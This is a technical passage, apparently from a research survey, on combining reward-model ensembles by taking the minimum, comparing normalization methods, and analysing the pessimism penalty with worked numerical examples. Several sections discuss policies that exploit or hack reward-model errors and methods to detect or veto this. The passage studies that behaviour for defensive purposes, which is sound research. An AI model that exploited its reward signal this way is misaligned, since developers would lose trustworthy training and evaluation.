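The mismatch can be worse when the reward models measure different things. Suppose a helpfulness score runs from −4 to 6 and a safety score is a probability from 0 to 1. The minimum is always the safety score when helpfulness is above 1, and always the helpfulness score when helpfulness is below 0, regardless of how safe the response is.

| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Minimum |
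|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough, with a small risk | 5 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Barely adequate, slightly safer | 1.2 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Thorough but dangerous | 5 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Useless but harmless | −1 | 0.99 | −1 |
| Slightly less useless, dangerous | −0.5 | 0.02 | −0.5 |

The minimum is higher for the barely adequate answer than for the thorough one because of a 0.07 difference in safety. Among the useless answers, it is highest for the dangerous one. Even where safety affects the minimum, the narrow range of safety scores limits their effect on the policy. If the reference model gives only the two thorough answers, each half the time, the optimal policy at β = 1 still gives the dangerous one 29% of the time.

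Writing the same safety probabilities as log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), reverses both of the bad rankings, even though the safety model's judgements have not changed. The thorough answer now has a minimum of 2.2, against 1.2 for the barely adequate one, and the harmless but useless answer has a minimum of −1, against −3.9 for the dangerous one. But a safety score of zero now means a 50% chance of being safe, and taking the minimum makes this equivalent to a helpfulness score of zero. The developer has to decide whether the two should be equivalent.

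### Confidence or miscalibration

In the example with z and 3z, dividing R2 by 3 would make the members identical. This is the right correction if R2's scores are more spread out because it was trained for too long. But if the larger spread comes from learning on cleaner labels, a score gap of 3 may correctly predict a 95% preference, and dividing by 3 loses that information. The two members have the same accuracy in either case, because accuracy depends only on the order of the scores.

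A developer can partly settle the question with held-out comparisons, by collecting pairs on which R2's scores differ by about 3 and counting how often annotators prefer the higher-scoring response. If they prefer it only 73% of the time, R2's scale is too wide for those annotators. This check is least precise for large gaps, where a small error in the measured probability changes the implied gap a lot. Moving from 50% to 51% changes the gap by 0.04, while moving from 98% to 99% changes it by 0.7. The check also covers only the kinds of responses in the test data, and the policy may later produce others.

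Two members can both pass the check and still have different scales. Sun and colleagues describe an annotator who picks the better response with probability σ(a · Δ), where Δ is the true difference in quality and a (their β) is the annotator's reliability. If one member learns from careful annotators with a = 3 and another from hurried ones with a = 1, their scores will be 3z and z, and both will predict their own annotators' choices correctly. Because comparisons determine only the product a · Δ, they cannot show whether the wider gaps come from more reliable annotators or from larger differences in quality. Separating the two requires other evidence, such as responses of known quality, so rescaling the members involves a judgement about why their spreads differ.

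A wide reward gap does not show that people agree, either. Zhang and colleagues found that reward models gave similar gaps whether annotators agreed or disagreed about a pair. On MultiPref pairs that most annotators had called a tie, the model trained on majority votes still gave the response it scored higher an average 66% chance of winning.

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to rank responses correctly, because any increasing transformation of the true reward has the same best response. Correct ranking is enough for best-of-n with one model. The minimum compares scores from different models, so correct ranking within each model does not protect it from differences in scale.

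### Differences between equally good answers

Some of a reward model's spread reflects no difference in quality at all. Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discretizing Reward Models*, call a model oversensitive when it gives different scores to equally good responses. They measure two things, ignoring any gap no larger than a tolerance ε:

- **Discriminative ability** is the probability that the better of two responses scores more than ε above the other.
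- **Specificity** is the probability that two equally good responses score within ε of each other.

A model can always rank good responses above bad ones and still have low specificity. Suppose neighbouring quality levels are s points apart and each score has an error drawn uniformly from −s/2 to s/2. Scores from different levels never overlap, so the model always ranks those responses correctly. But the scores of two responses at the same level differ by more than a tenth of s 81% of the time.

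One example is a request to name a 2019 Wimbledon winner, which has several correct answers. Skywork V1 gave −1.3 to Novak Djokovic, the men's singles champion, and −19.3 to Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles. It gave −18.8 to Jack Sock, a wrong answer. ArmoRM gave Djokovic 0.084, Farah 0.032 and Sock 0.035. Both models put Sock above Farah, so rescaling their scores and taking the minimum would not correct the error.

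They then tested four models on the part of RewardBench 2 designed for ties. They normalized the scores for each prompt and set the tolerance at 10% of the spread. The table also shows the results after they applied their remedy, which groups similar scores together.

| Model | Discriminative ability, raw | Specificity, raw | Discriminative ability, grouped | Specificity, grouped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
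| Skywork V1 | 99.2% | 42.4% | 97.4% | 52.5% |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1% | 45.2% | 96.0% | 50.4% |
| GRM | 97.0% | 41.4% | 82.6% | 78.5% |
| ArmoRM | 93.3% | 35.4% | 85.4% | 56.0% |

With raw scores, 55% to 65% of the supposedly equal pairs differed by more than the tolerance. The test counts all wrong answers to a prompt as equally bad, so some of these differences may be legitimate. Even so, the results are a reason not to treat a model's spread as a measure of how much quality varies. Rescaling two members to the same spread also enlarges or shrinks their meaningless differences. Under the minimum, the narrow member in the earlier example sets the reward for every good response, so its meaningless differences would determine which of several equally good answers the policy favours.

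The grouping method runs the reward model four times with small random parts of the network switched off, to roughly estimate each score's uncertainty. It groups responses whose scores probably differ by less than a threshold Δ, then replaces the scores with the groups' ranks. Because the models' scores are on different scales, Viswanathan and colleagues needed labels to set Δ for each model, so they used 13 handwritten prompts on which they had marked the equally good answers. They set Δ at 10 points for both Skywork models, 5 for GRM and 0.08 for ArmoRM.

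They also used the grouped scores to train the small language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In 10 of 24 comparisons, the resulting policy beat the one trained on raw scores by more than one standard deviation, and they report no significant losses. But in one comparison, the average score on the MATH benchmark fell from 51.6 to 33.4 after one of three runs failed. The drop did not count as significant because the scores varied so much between runs. They trained on one reward model at a time, so the results do not show whether grouping would help the minimum. If one member scored each response z, another scored it 3z, and a developer used the same Δ for both, the second member would split the responses into more groups, and the ranks would again have different scales.

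## How the choice of normalization changes the result

Differences in offset and scale can determine which reward model gives the lowest score, so a developer who takes the minimum will usually want to normalize the scores first. Any normalization relies on an assumption about when scores from two models mean the same thing. Standardizing over a dataset, for example, treats every model's average score as equivalent. A different assumption can change which model gives the minimum and which response ranks highest, even with the same reward models.

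### The main options

In the table, m and s are the mean and standard deviation of a member's scores, computed over either a fixed dataset or several responses to prompt x. y_ref is the reference response.

| Normalization | Formula for member i | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over a fixed dataset | (R_i(x,y) − m_i) / s_i | Global offset and overall scale | Offsets and scales that vary by prompt |
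| Over responses to one prompt | (R_i(x,y) − m_i(x)) / s_i(x) | Offset and scale on that prompt | Dependence on which responses are in the set |
| Reference response | R_i(x,y) − R_i(x,y_ref) | Offset on that prompt | Scale, and the member's error on y_ref |
| Ranks or quantiles | Share of comparison responses that member i scores below y | Offset and any stretching of the scale | Dependence on the comparison responses |
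| Log-sigmoid | log σ(R_i(x,y) − R_i(x,y_ref)) | Offset on that prompt, and most of the gap between very good responses | Scale, and the member's error on y_ref |

Standardizing over a fixed dataset is the simplest option, and a response's standardized score doesn't depend on which other responses it is compared with. But it can create a scale mismatch. Suppose two members' scores both have a standard deviation of 1 within each prompt, but only member 2's offset varies between prompts, with a standard deviation of 3. Member 2's standard deviation over the whole dataset is then √(1 + 9), or about 3.2. Dividing by it shrinks member 2's gaps between responses to less than a third of member 1's, although the gaps were equal before standardization. A developer can avoid this by measuring the spread within each prompt and averaging over prompts, but the offsets would still vary by prompt.

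### Standardizing the responses to one prompt

*DARC* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) standardizes scores within each prompt. Its method chooses among responses a language model has already generated and can use several reward models, each of which scores several lightly reworded versions of every response. For each reward model, the method subtracts the mean of all these scores for the prompt and divides by their standard deviation. Variation between rewordings increases the standard deviation, so a reward model whose scores change a lot with wording ends up with smaller gaps between responses. If its scores vary as much between rewordings as between responses, the gaps shrink by about 30%.

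The method then combines the members with a soft minimum,

−(1/γ) · log[(1/k) Σ exp(−γ V_i)],

where V_i is member i's standardized score for the response, lowered if the score varies between rewordings. As γ grows, this approaches the ordinary minimum. Zou and colleagues call the normalization optional but recommended. Their default setup uses a single reward model, for which it makes no essential difference, so results from that setup do not test it.

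Standardizing within a prompt has a side effect that matters for the minimum. In the following example, two members score responses A, B and C, and then a fourth response, D, joins the set. Each pair gives member 1's score, then member 2's.

| Response | Raw scores | Raw minimum | Standardized without D | Minimum without D | Standardized with D | Minimum with D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 1.2) | 1.2 | (1.07, 0.16) | 0.16 | (1.15, 0.60) | **0.60** |
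| B | (2, 2) | **2** | (0.27, 1.14) | **0.27** | (0.23, 0.86) | 0.23 |
| C | (0, 0) | 0 | (−1.34, −1.30) | −1.34 | (−1.61, 0.22) | −1.61 |
| D | (2, −6) | −6 | – | – | (0.23, −1.69) | −1.69 |

The raw minimum picks B with or without D. After standardization, B wins when there are three responses and A wins when there are four, although D itself has the lowest minimum. (The standard deviations here divide by the number of responses. Dividing by one less would multiply all the scores in a set by the same factor and leave the winners unchanged.)

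The reversal happens because adding D lowers member 2's average from 1.07 to −0.7. A's score of 1.2 is barely above the first average but well above the second. B's minimum comes from member 1, whose average hardly changes. Subtracting the averages without dividing by the spreads produces the same reversal, but dividing without subtracting leaves B ahead with or without D. A soft minimum with γ = 1 also switches from B to A.

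The mean of the raw scores picks A in both cases, but the mean of the standardized scores also switches, from B to A. Only the division step of standardization affects which option has the highest mean. D makes member 2's spread almost four times as large, so member 2's preference for B gets less weight.

In best-of-n sampling, whether the policy produces D is down to chance. If two users sent the same prompt and the policy produced A and B for both but D for only one, the users would get different answers because of a poor response that neither sees. In training, the reward gap between A and B would depend on what else the policy sampled.

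Standardizing can also make the minimum select a response that one member overrates, which the minimum is meant to prevent. Suppose both members score three responses 2, 1 and 0, and a fourth response deserves a 1. Member 2 gives it 1, but member 1 gives it 10. The minimum of the raw scores is highest for the response scored 2. After standardization, that response has a minimum of −0.32, because the overrating raises member 1's average to 3.25. The overrated response has a minimum of 0, because its score from member 2 equals that member's average, so it wins. The minimum still caps the overrated response's reward, but the error lowers the rewards of its competitors. The overrated response wins whenever member 1 scores it above 5.

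### Ranks and quantiles

Ranks limit this kind of damage, because an overrated response can move each competitor down by only one place. In the last example, member 1 ranks the overrated response first and the best response second, so the best response still ranks above two-thirds of the others. Member 2 ties the overrated response with the middling one, so the overrated response scores 0.5 if a tie counts as half. The best response therefore wins, no matter how much member 1 overrates the other one.

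A response's rank still depends on which other responses are in the set. Among A, B and C, member 1 ranks A first and B second, while member 2 ranks B first and A second, so A and B tie with a minimum of 0.5. Adding D raises A's minimum to 0.67, because member 2 now places A above two of three competitors, and A wins. A developer can remove this dependence by comparing each response with a fixed sample of responses to the same prompt, which turns the rank into a quantile. However, once a member scores a response above the whole sample, the quantile stops rising, and the policy gets no reward for improving further on that member.

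The drawback of ranks is that they ignore how far apart the scores are. A reward model that scores three responses 2.00, 1.99 and 1.98 produces the same ranks as one that scores them 5, 0 and −5.

### Reference responses and the log-sigmoid

Subtracting the score of one reference response, y_ref, removes each member's offset on the prompt. Adding D to the set then no longer changes the result, but the choice of reference does. If the reference is C, both members already score it 0, so the scores stay the same and B wins. If the reference is A, both members score A at 0 and member 1 scores B at −1, so A wins. B wins for the same reason when B is the reference. Errors in the reference's score also affect the other scores. If one member overrates y_ref by 2 points, subtracting that score lowers all of that member's other scores by 2, so that member sets the minimum more often.

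*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal et al., 2024) gives the reference a more definite meaning by defining a good response as one that people would prefer to it. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that a response is good is σ(R(x,y) − R(x,y_ref)), and the paper uses the logarithm of this probability as the reward. The subtraction has to come before the log-sigmoid, because a nonlinear function would otherwise give different results for different arbitrary offsets.

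The transformed reward is nearly linear well below the reference and nearly flat well above it. A response with a 99.9% chance of beating the reference has about ten times the odds of one with a 99% chance. At β = 1, the raw reward would make the policy favour the first response by an extra factor of 10, compared with only 1.01 for the log-sigmoid. For helpfulness, Wang and colleagues set the reference at the 85th percentile of the scores of 64 responses from the starting model, which makes the reference depend less on any one response. For harmlessness, they used variations of "I can't answer that" as the reference.

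Taking the minimum of these transformed rewards adds less than it may seem to. The log-sigmoid always rises with its input, so the lowest member before the transformation is also the lowest after it:

min over i of log σ(R_i − R_i,ref) = log σ(min over i of (R_i − R_i,ref)).

The choice of reference can change which reward model gives the minimum. The log-sigmoid does not change this, so it does not correct a scale mismatch. If one model scores each response z above the reference and another scores it 3z above, each still gives the minimum on the same responses as before. The log-sigmoid does change how strongly a trained policy responds to the reward.

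Wang and colleagues added their transformed rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness. If judgements of the two properties are independent, the sum is the logarithm of the probability that a response is good on both. They compare a response with a 90% chance of being good on each property with a response whose chances are 45% and 99%. Here is how strongly each rule would favour the balanced response at β = 1:

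| Rule | Raw reward gap from the reference | Log-sigmoid |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1 | 1.8 |
| Minimum | 11 | 2 |

With the log-sigmoid, the sum behaves much like the minimum. Policies trained on this sum did better than policies trained on a sum of raw rewards at every KL level tested. But the independence assumption would not suit an ensemble whose members all score the same property. Five identical members would multiply the transformed reward by five, which has the same effect as dividing β by five, but would leave the minimum unchanged.

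Clipping extreme scores is another bounded transform. Zou and colleagues clip raw scores to between −10 and 10, a range they chose because it would rarely affect their reward model. The same limits would erase most of the differences between some other models' scores. On the one-word test that Christian and colleagues ran, for example, nearly all of Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B's scores would become −10. A developer with a mixed ensemble would have to centre each model's scores before clipping them.

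### Small spreads and lost confidence

Dividing a member's scores on each prompt by their standard deviation gives every prompt the same spread, even when the scores differ only by noise. Suppose member 1 scores three responses 1.99, 2.00 and 2.01, and the differences are noise. The scores have a standard deviation of 0.008, so the standardized scores are −1.22, 0 and 1.22. Only the ratio of the score gaps to β matters, so training on this prompt with member 1's standardized scores alone and β set to 1 is equivalent to using its raw scores with β set to 0.008.

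Under the minimum, this noise can override a member that distinguishes the responses. Suppose member 2 scores the same three responses 3, 2 and 0. If the developer only centres the scores, member 1 sets the minimum for the first two responses, and these minimums differ by 0.01, which hardly affects the policy. With standardization, member 1 still sets both minimums, but they differ by 1.22. At β = 1, that difference multiplies the odds of the second response against the first by 3.4, although member 2's original score is one point higher for the first.

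With only two responses, standardizing turns any gap between their rewards into scores of 1 and −1. Banerjee and colleagues used an ensemble of twenty heads for their PPO experiments, and the heads ordered held-out pairs correctly 58.6% of the time on average. The average loss per head was 0.68, barely below the 0.69 that a model would get by giving each response in every pair a 50% chance of being preferred. Standardizing each pair would give these heads a gap of 2, which under the Bradley-Terry model means an 88% chance that the higher-scoring response is preferred.

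The usual safeguard is to divide by s(x) + δ, where δ is a small constant. A δ only large enough to prevent division by zero does little to reduce the effect of noise. A δ of 0.1 would shrink the noisy gap in the example from 1.22 to 0.09. But ArmoRM's scores on the one-word test varied so little that the same δ would give them a standardized spread below 0.25, again narrower than the other members'. The right δ depends on how much noise each member has, which can't be determined from its spread alone.

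Normalizing rewards within each prompt removes real differences in confidence along with the noise. A prompt on which all the responses are about equally good gets the same range of rewards as one on which a single response is dangerous. Standardizing over a fixed dataset keeps these differences between prompts but still erases differences in confidence between reward models.

### When the statistics go out of date

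A developer can compute m and s once, from the reference model's responses, so that competing responses don't affect each other's scores. But as the policy moves away from the reference model, these statistics no longer describe the responses it writes. If two members both start with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the policy's responses might later average 4 under member 1 and 1 under member 2. If the standard deviations are still 1 and the errors are independent, member 2 would set the minimum about 98% of the time.

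Whether that is a fault depends on why the averages separated. If member 1 is overrating the new responses, member 2 should set the minimum, and keeping the old statistics preserves the gap between the averages. Recomputing them on the new responses would reset both averages to 0 and hide the drift. Keeping an outdated spread is harder to justify. If member 1's scores for the new responses have a spread of only 0.3 while member 2's still have a spread of 1, dividing both by the original spread of 1 leaves the members on different scales.

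Recomputing the statistics throughout training can also give the same response different rewards at different times. The standardized scores in each batch average 0 by construction, so their average can't show whether the policy is improving. Developers need the raw scores to track improvement, and Zou and colleagues report their results on each reward model's raw scale.

*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) uses both kinds of comparison to train image generators. The method standardizes each reward over the current batch, so the statistics change with the policy. But it checks for some forms of drift, such as cartoons becoming too photorealistic, by comparing the policy's image with one from the frozen base model. Such drift can be hard to judge from a single image.

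In one method, when a check finds that an image exploits the preference reward, a veto lowers any positive standardized preference score to 0, which is the same as taking the minimum of the score and 0. Normalization sets 0 at the batch average, so the size of the penalty depends on the other scores in the batch. Suppose nine of ten images exploit the reward and score 5, while the tenth does not and scores 3. Their standardized scores are 0.33 and −3. The veto lowers the nine from 0.33 to 0, which still leaves them 3 points above the tenth. The veto would work better against an exploit that was still rare.

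### Standardizing rewards before adding them

Several 2026 papers standardize each reward before combining it with others. They all mainly add the rewards, so they show the harm a scale mismatch can do but do not test the minimum over an ensemble.

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) modifies a training algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). GRPO generates several responses to a prompt, standardizes their rewards within that group, and uses the results to decide which responses to make more likely. When there are several rewards, developers usually add them up and standardize the total. GDPO instead standardizes each reward within the group, adds the results, and then standardizes the sums over the whole batch.

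The stated motive for GDPO is that GRPO loses information. Suppose there are two responses and two rewards that can each be 0 or 1. If the first response earns neither reward and the second earns one, GRPO gives them advantages of −0.71 and 0.71. It gives the same advantages if the second response earns both rewards. GDPO gives −0.71 and 0.71 in the first case and −1.41 and 1.41 in the second.

Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools, using a correctness reward from −3 to 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1. They averaged the results over five runs.

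| Method | Average accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

The 0% result is a reason not to drop the division altogether. When all the responses in a group are equally correct, dividing by the small remaining spread may amplify the format reward. Besides amplifying noise, the division can strengthen a real signal that would otherwise be too weak.

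In a mathematics task, two rewards had unequal influence even though each was either 0 or 1. One was for correct answers and the other for staying under 4,000 tokens. The models learned the easier length rule first, which lowered their accuracy. Halving the weight on the length reward had little effect. On the AIME competition problems, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 55.4% before training, 50.2% after GRPO and 53.1% after GDPO.

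When Liu and colleagues gave the length reward only for correct answers, accuracy under GDPO rose to 57.7%, but the share of overlong responses also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%. Because the length and correctness rewards are each 0 or 1, this conditional reward equals the minimum of the two. Both rewards already had the same zero and unit, so the minimum was meaningful without normalization. However, Liu and colleagues added this minimum to the correctness reward, and the two rewards were not estimates of the same quantity.

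Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026), in *Two is better than one*, measured how far one reward can dominate. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems without using the correct answers. One reward was the share of seven sampled responses that reached the same answer, with a small bonus for format, and the other was the model's confidence in each word it generated. If s_i is the spread of reward i within a group, w_i is its chosen weight and z_i is its standardized value, then adding first and standardizing afterwards gives

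Σ w_i · (s_i / s_total) · z_i.

The effective weight of each reward is proportional to w_i · s_i, even if the developer meant w_i alone to set it. In one experiment, the confidence reward's gradient, which measures how strongly it pushed on the policy, was 10 to 20 times as large as the agreement reward's. Standardizing each reward first made the two gradients similar in size.

Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, peaked at 73.0% when each reward was standardized separately and at 69.4% without standardization. By training step 280, accuracy had fallen to 67.2% and 46.5%, respectively. Each result comes from a single run, so the difference at the peak could be chance, though the later gap is large. Balance between the rewards may have mattered so much because training on either one alone eventually brought accuracy to zero.

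Ban, Xie and colleagues (*Arena-T2I Hard*, 2026) found a similar problem in image generation, where the reward with the largest variance dominated a weighted sum. They standardized a preference reward and a checklist of prompt requirements separately before adding them. Over 1,250 training steps, the preference score rose by 3.5% and the checklist score by 10.5%, whereas training on either reward alone lowered the other score. The comparison with single-reward training mostly shows the value of using both rewards, but they also report a better trade-off than with an ordinary weighted sum.

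The scale mismatch that let the confidence reward dominate the sum could have had the opposite effect under the minimum. If Joarder and colleagues had taken the minimum of their raw rewards, and the confidence reward had always stayed above the highest possible agreement reward, the confidence reward would have had no effect.

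## Why the minimum is pessimistic even when the models are comparable

Matching the reward models' offsets and scales makes a score of 2 mean the same thing from each of them. The minimum will still usually be lower than the score a response deserves, because every model makes errors and the rule always takes the lowest score. The shortfall depends on the number of models and how much they disagree about that response.

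### How far the minimum falls below the mean

Suppose each of k members scores a response at its true quality m plus an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. (Here σ is a number, not the function in the Bradley-Terry formula.) With two members, the minimum is their average minus half the distance between them:

min(R1, R2) = (R1 + R2)/2 − |R1 − R2|/2.

The average has an expected value of m. The difference R1 − R2 is normal with standard deviation √2 · σ, so its expected size is √(2/π) times that, or 2σ/√π. Half of this is σ/√π, about 0.56σ. For any number of members,

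E[min] = m − c_k σ,

where c_k is the expected maximum of k draws from a standard normal distribution.

| Members, k | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c_k | 0.56 | 0.85 | 1.03 | 1.16 | 1.54 | 2.51 |

*Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble* (An, Moon and colleagues, 2021) uses a closed-form approximation, Φ⁻¹((k − π/8)/(k − π/4 + 1)), where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. The approximation is slightly too high, giving 0.60 for two members and 1.56 for ten.

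Reward models trained on the same data tend to make similar errors, which narrows the gap. If every pair of members has an error correlation of ρ, each error is the sum of a shared part with variance ρσ² and a separate part with variance (1 − ρ)σ². The shared part raises or lowers all the scores together, so it moves the minimum by the same amount and adds nothing to the gap. Only the separate parts count:

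E[min] = m − c_k σ √(1 − ρ).

At ρ = 0.75 the gap is half as large, and five members subtract 0.58σ, about as much as two independent members would.

A gap that is the same for every response to a prompt does no harm, because it cancels like any other offset. The minimum is then only a noisier version of the mean. With five independent members, its standard deviation is 0.67σ, compared with 0.45σ for the mean.

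### A hidden penalty on disagreement

The harm comes when σ differs between responses. Suppose response A has a mean score of 1.0 and response B has a mean score of 1.6. The members' errors are independent, with a standard deviation of 0.2 on A and 0.8 on B.

| Members | Expected minimum for A | Expected minimum for B | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.60 | B |
| 2 | 0.89 | 1.15 | B |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.92 | B |
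| 4 | 0.79 | 0.78 | A |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.67 | A |
| 10 | 0.69 | 0.37 | A |

B's mean is 0.6 higher, but its standard deviation is also 0.6 larger, so the order reverses once c_k exceeds 1. This happens when the fourth member is added, although neither response has changed and the new member is as good as the first three. With a correlation of 0.5, the reversal would take eight members. The table gives averages over many possible ensembles. In any one ensemble of three or four members, the errors in B's scores are large enough for either response to win.

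The minimum therefore acts like the mean minus a penalty for disagreement, and the number of members sets the size of the penalty. UWO sets it with an explicit weight, λ, which WCO lacks. A developer using WCO who goes from three members to ten nearly doubles the penalty, perhaps intending only to get a more reliable estimate.

Reward models trained on the same comparisons usually agree most about responses that resemble the training data, so the largest penalties tend to fall on unusual responses. These include responses that exploit an error in a reward model and responses that are better than anything in the data. If the models disagree equally about both kinds, the penalty is the same.

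### One member's veto

The normal model understates the problem when members occasionally make large errors. A score that is far too low sets the reward, while one that is far too high usually has no effect on the minimum. If each member independently gives 5% of good responses a very low score, at least one member will do so for 14% of good responses in an ensemble of three, 23% in an ensemble of five, and 40% in an ensemble of ten.

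One member can also be noisier than the others in general. Suppose four members have errors with a standard deviation of 0.2 and the fifth has a standard deviation of 1.0. The fifth sets the minimum about 42% of the time, and the expected gap is about 0.5, compared with 0.23 if all five were equally precise. Under the mean, the noisy member would have a weight of one-fifth and wouldn't lower the expected reward.

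Hahami and colleagues illustrate the veto with an ensemble of ten in which eight members rate a response highly and two rate it as bad. They point out that WCO uses only the lowest score. If the high scores are 2 and the low ones −2, the minimum is −2 whether two members give the low score or nine do. With nine low scores instead of two, the mean falls from 1.2 to −1.6, and a soft minimum with γ = 1 falls from −0.46 to −1.90.

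### When the veto is right

The two members that give the response a low score may be the only correct ones. If the policy has found an error that eight of the ten share, a majority vote would approve the response and the mean would still reward it. Of these rules, only a veto lets a small minority block the response.

Whether a minority of members should be able to veto a response depends on how many of the responses exploit an error that most members share. Suppose each of ten members flags 5% of sound responses and 20% of these exploits, and that the flags are otherwise independent. Exactly two flags are then about four times as likely for an exploit as for a sound response. If 1% of responses are exploits, two flags raise the probability of an exploit to only 4%, so the veto will usually block a sound response. If half are exploits, the probability is 80%. The minimum applies the same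 veto in both cases, although a policy near the reference model is more like the first, and one that has been optimized against its learned reward for a long time may be more like the second.

There is some evidence that optimization moves the policy towards responses on which the reward models disagree. When Coste and colleagues trained a policy on the mean of five reward models, the variance among the models' scores almost tripled during training. With 25% of the labels deliberately wrong, the variance started much higher and still grew about 2.5 times, whereas under UWO with λ = 0.1 it grew by about 20%. This fits their explanation that the policy trained on the mean was exploiting models that overrated its responses. But the variance would also grow if the policy were writing less familiar text, some of it good.

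Disagreement is also an imperfect sign of error. According to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026), Gleave and Irving found that disagreement among language reward models was only weakly related to their errors. Gleave and Irving attributed this partly to fine-tuning all the models from the same language model, as Coste and colleagues also did.

### Minima in earlier reinforcement learning

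Researchers took minima over learned estimates before they applied the idea to language models. In Q-learning, an agent estimates the value of each action, which is the total reward the agent can expect after taking that action. It updates these estimates using the highest-valued action in the next situation. Picking the highest of several noisy estimates favours overestimates, and taking the minimum over several estimators can offset this bias.

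Choosing the action with the highest estimated value favours overestimates, and taking the minimum over several estimators offsets this. Lan, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *Maxmin Q-learning*, calculated the resulting bias when all the actions are equally good and the errors are spread evenly between −τ and τ. With eight actions, the average bias before discounting for delay is +0.78τ for one estimator, +0.40τ for two, +0.13τ for three and −0.06τ for four, and it approaches −τ as the number of estimators grows. Some pessimism therefore only cancels the overestimation caused by selection, and the right amount depends on how many actions the agent chooses from.

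They also tested the effect of too much downward bias, using a small problem in which one choice led to eight actions with noisy rewards and the other to a certain reward of zero. Pessimism hurt when the noisy rewards were slightly positive on average. Double Q-learning, a related algorithm with a strong downward bias, settled on the wrong choice, and the minimum over two to eight estimators moved towards the right one more slowly than ordinary Q-learning. Pessimism helped when the noisy rewards were slightly negative on average, and Double Q-learning was fastest, followed by the minimum over the larger ensembles.

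Pessimism has a stronger justification in offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed record of past actions and can't try new ones to correct an overestimate. An and colleagues took the minimum over as many as 500 value estimates in simulated robot tasks. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert 100, the score on a hopping-robot task rose from 0.8 with two estimates to 100.3 with 500. Across 18 movement tasks, the average was 84.5, compared with 16.2 for two estimates and 73.7 for CQL, the leading earlier method.

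They also measured the gap between the mean and the minimum during training. The gap was much larger for random actions than for actions in the recorded data, and adding estimates increased this difference. The hidden penalty was working as intended, on a problem where unfamiliar actions were often bad.

The large ensembles were necessary partly because the estimates were too similar. An and colleagues found that they tended to rise and fall together as the action changed, which left some unfamiliar actions with little penalty. As a rough guide, the correlation formula implies that 500 members at ρ = 0.9 subtract 0.96σ, less than four independent members would. When the estimates were trained to differ, fewer than 50 members gave similar results on the hopping tasks.

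Taking the minimum did not help on every task. One task had a robot hand manipulate a pen, with only 5,000 recorded steps from human demonstrations as data. The minimum scored 9.5 there, while imitating the demonstrations scored 25.8. The version that trained the estimates to differ scored 52.1. Since that change tends to increase the penalty near the recorded data, too much pessimism may not have caused the minimum's low score.

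*ENOTO* (Zhao, Hao and colleagues, 2023) reports a clearer case of excessive pessimism. The researchers trained agents on recorded data and then let them continue learning by trial and error. Taking the minimum over all the estimates kept this second stage stable, but the researchers judged it "still too conservative" because the agents improved slowly. Averaging the minima over all pairs of estimates worked better, while the plain mean did poorly. With independent normal errors, the average over pairs subtracts 0.56σ however many estimates there are, so the penalty that worked best was between no penalty and that of the full minimum. These agents could discover their mistakes by acting, which a policy trained against fixed reward models can't do.

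In *Why So Pessimistic?*, Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022) found that performance under the minimum fell sharply in 7 of 12 settings when they raised the number of estimates from 4 to 64. In harder maze tasks, the minimum failed with either number. They attribute these results, which could be mistaken for further evidence of excessive pessimism, to the common practice of training every estimate towards one shared, pessimistic target. Their analysis shows that when this target is the mean minus one standard deviation, the intended penalty can turn into a bonus. Their own method trained each estimate separately and did very well in the mazes while subtracting four or eight standard deviations, compared with about 2.3 for a minimum over 64 estimates by the normal formula. Separately trained reward models have no such shared target, so this failure should not carry over to them.

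Pessimism remains a standard principle in the field, and *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) teaches it for learning from fixed data. Newer methods often make the penalty explicit. *UNIQ* (2026), for example, subtracts a multiple of the ensemble's disagreement from its value estimates, so the penalty is small where the data is plentiful.

Unlike a reward model, which scores a finished response once, a value estimate becomes part of the target for the estimates of earlier steps, so a small penalty can build up over a long sequence of actions. The offline results support penalizing disagreement, but the number of estimates that worked in a robot task is a poor guide to how many reward models to use.

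### Adding members whose errors are correlated

Afrin and Shihab analyse how much a larger ensemble helps when a search procedure, such as best-of-n sampling, looks for the response with the highest combined score. They start with the mean. If the members' errors have equal variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of the mean's error is

v = σ² · [1/k + ρ(k − 1)/k].

As k grows, v approaches ρσ² rather than zero. Their main theorem connects this variance to the quality of the chosen response. If the errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, then the response with the highest mean score among n candidates is worse than the best candidate by, on average, at most

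2√(2v · log n).

For the proof, suppose the chosen response is one point worse than the best candidate. It scored at least as high, so its error must be at least one point higher. The loss in quality therefore can't exceed the gap between the largest and smallest errors among the n candidates, and each of those extremes is on average within √(2v · log n) of zero.

At ρ = 0.5, an unlimited number of members would reduce this bound by a factor of √2 compared with a single member. Going from 4 candidates to 16 increases the bound by the same factor, which would cancel the benefit. This is an upper bound, so the actual loss may be much smaller.

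The theorem covers the mean and other fixed weighted averages, but not the minimum. For normal errors, we can still compare the minimum with the mean directly. The table assumes σ = 1 and ρ = 0.5.

| Members | Error variance of the mean | Error variance of the minimum | Expected gap between mean and minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 1.09 |
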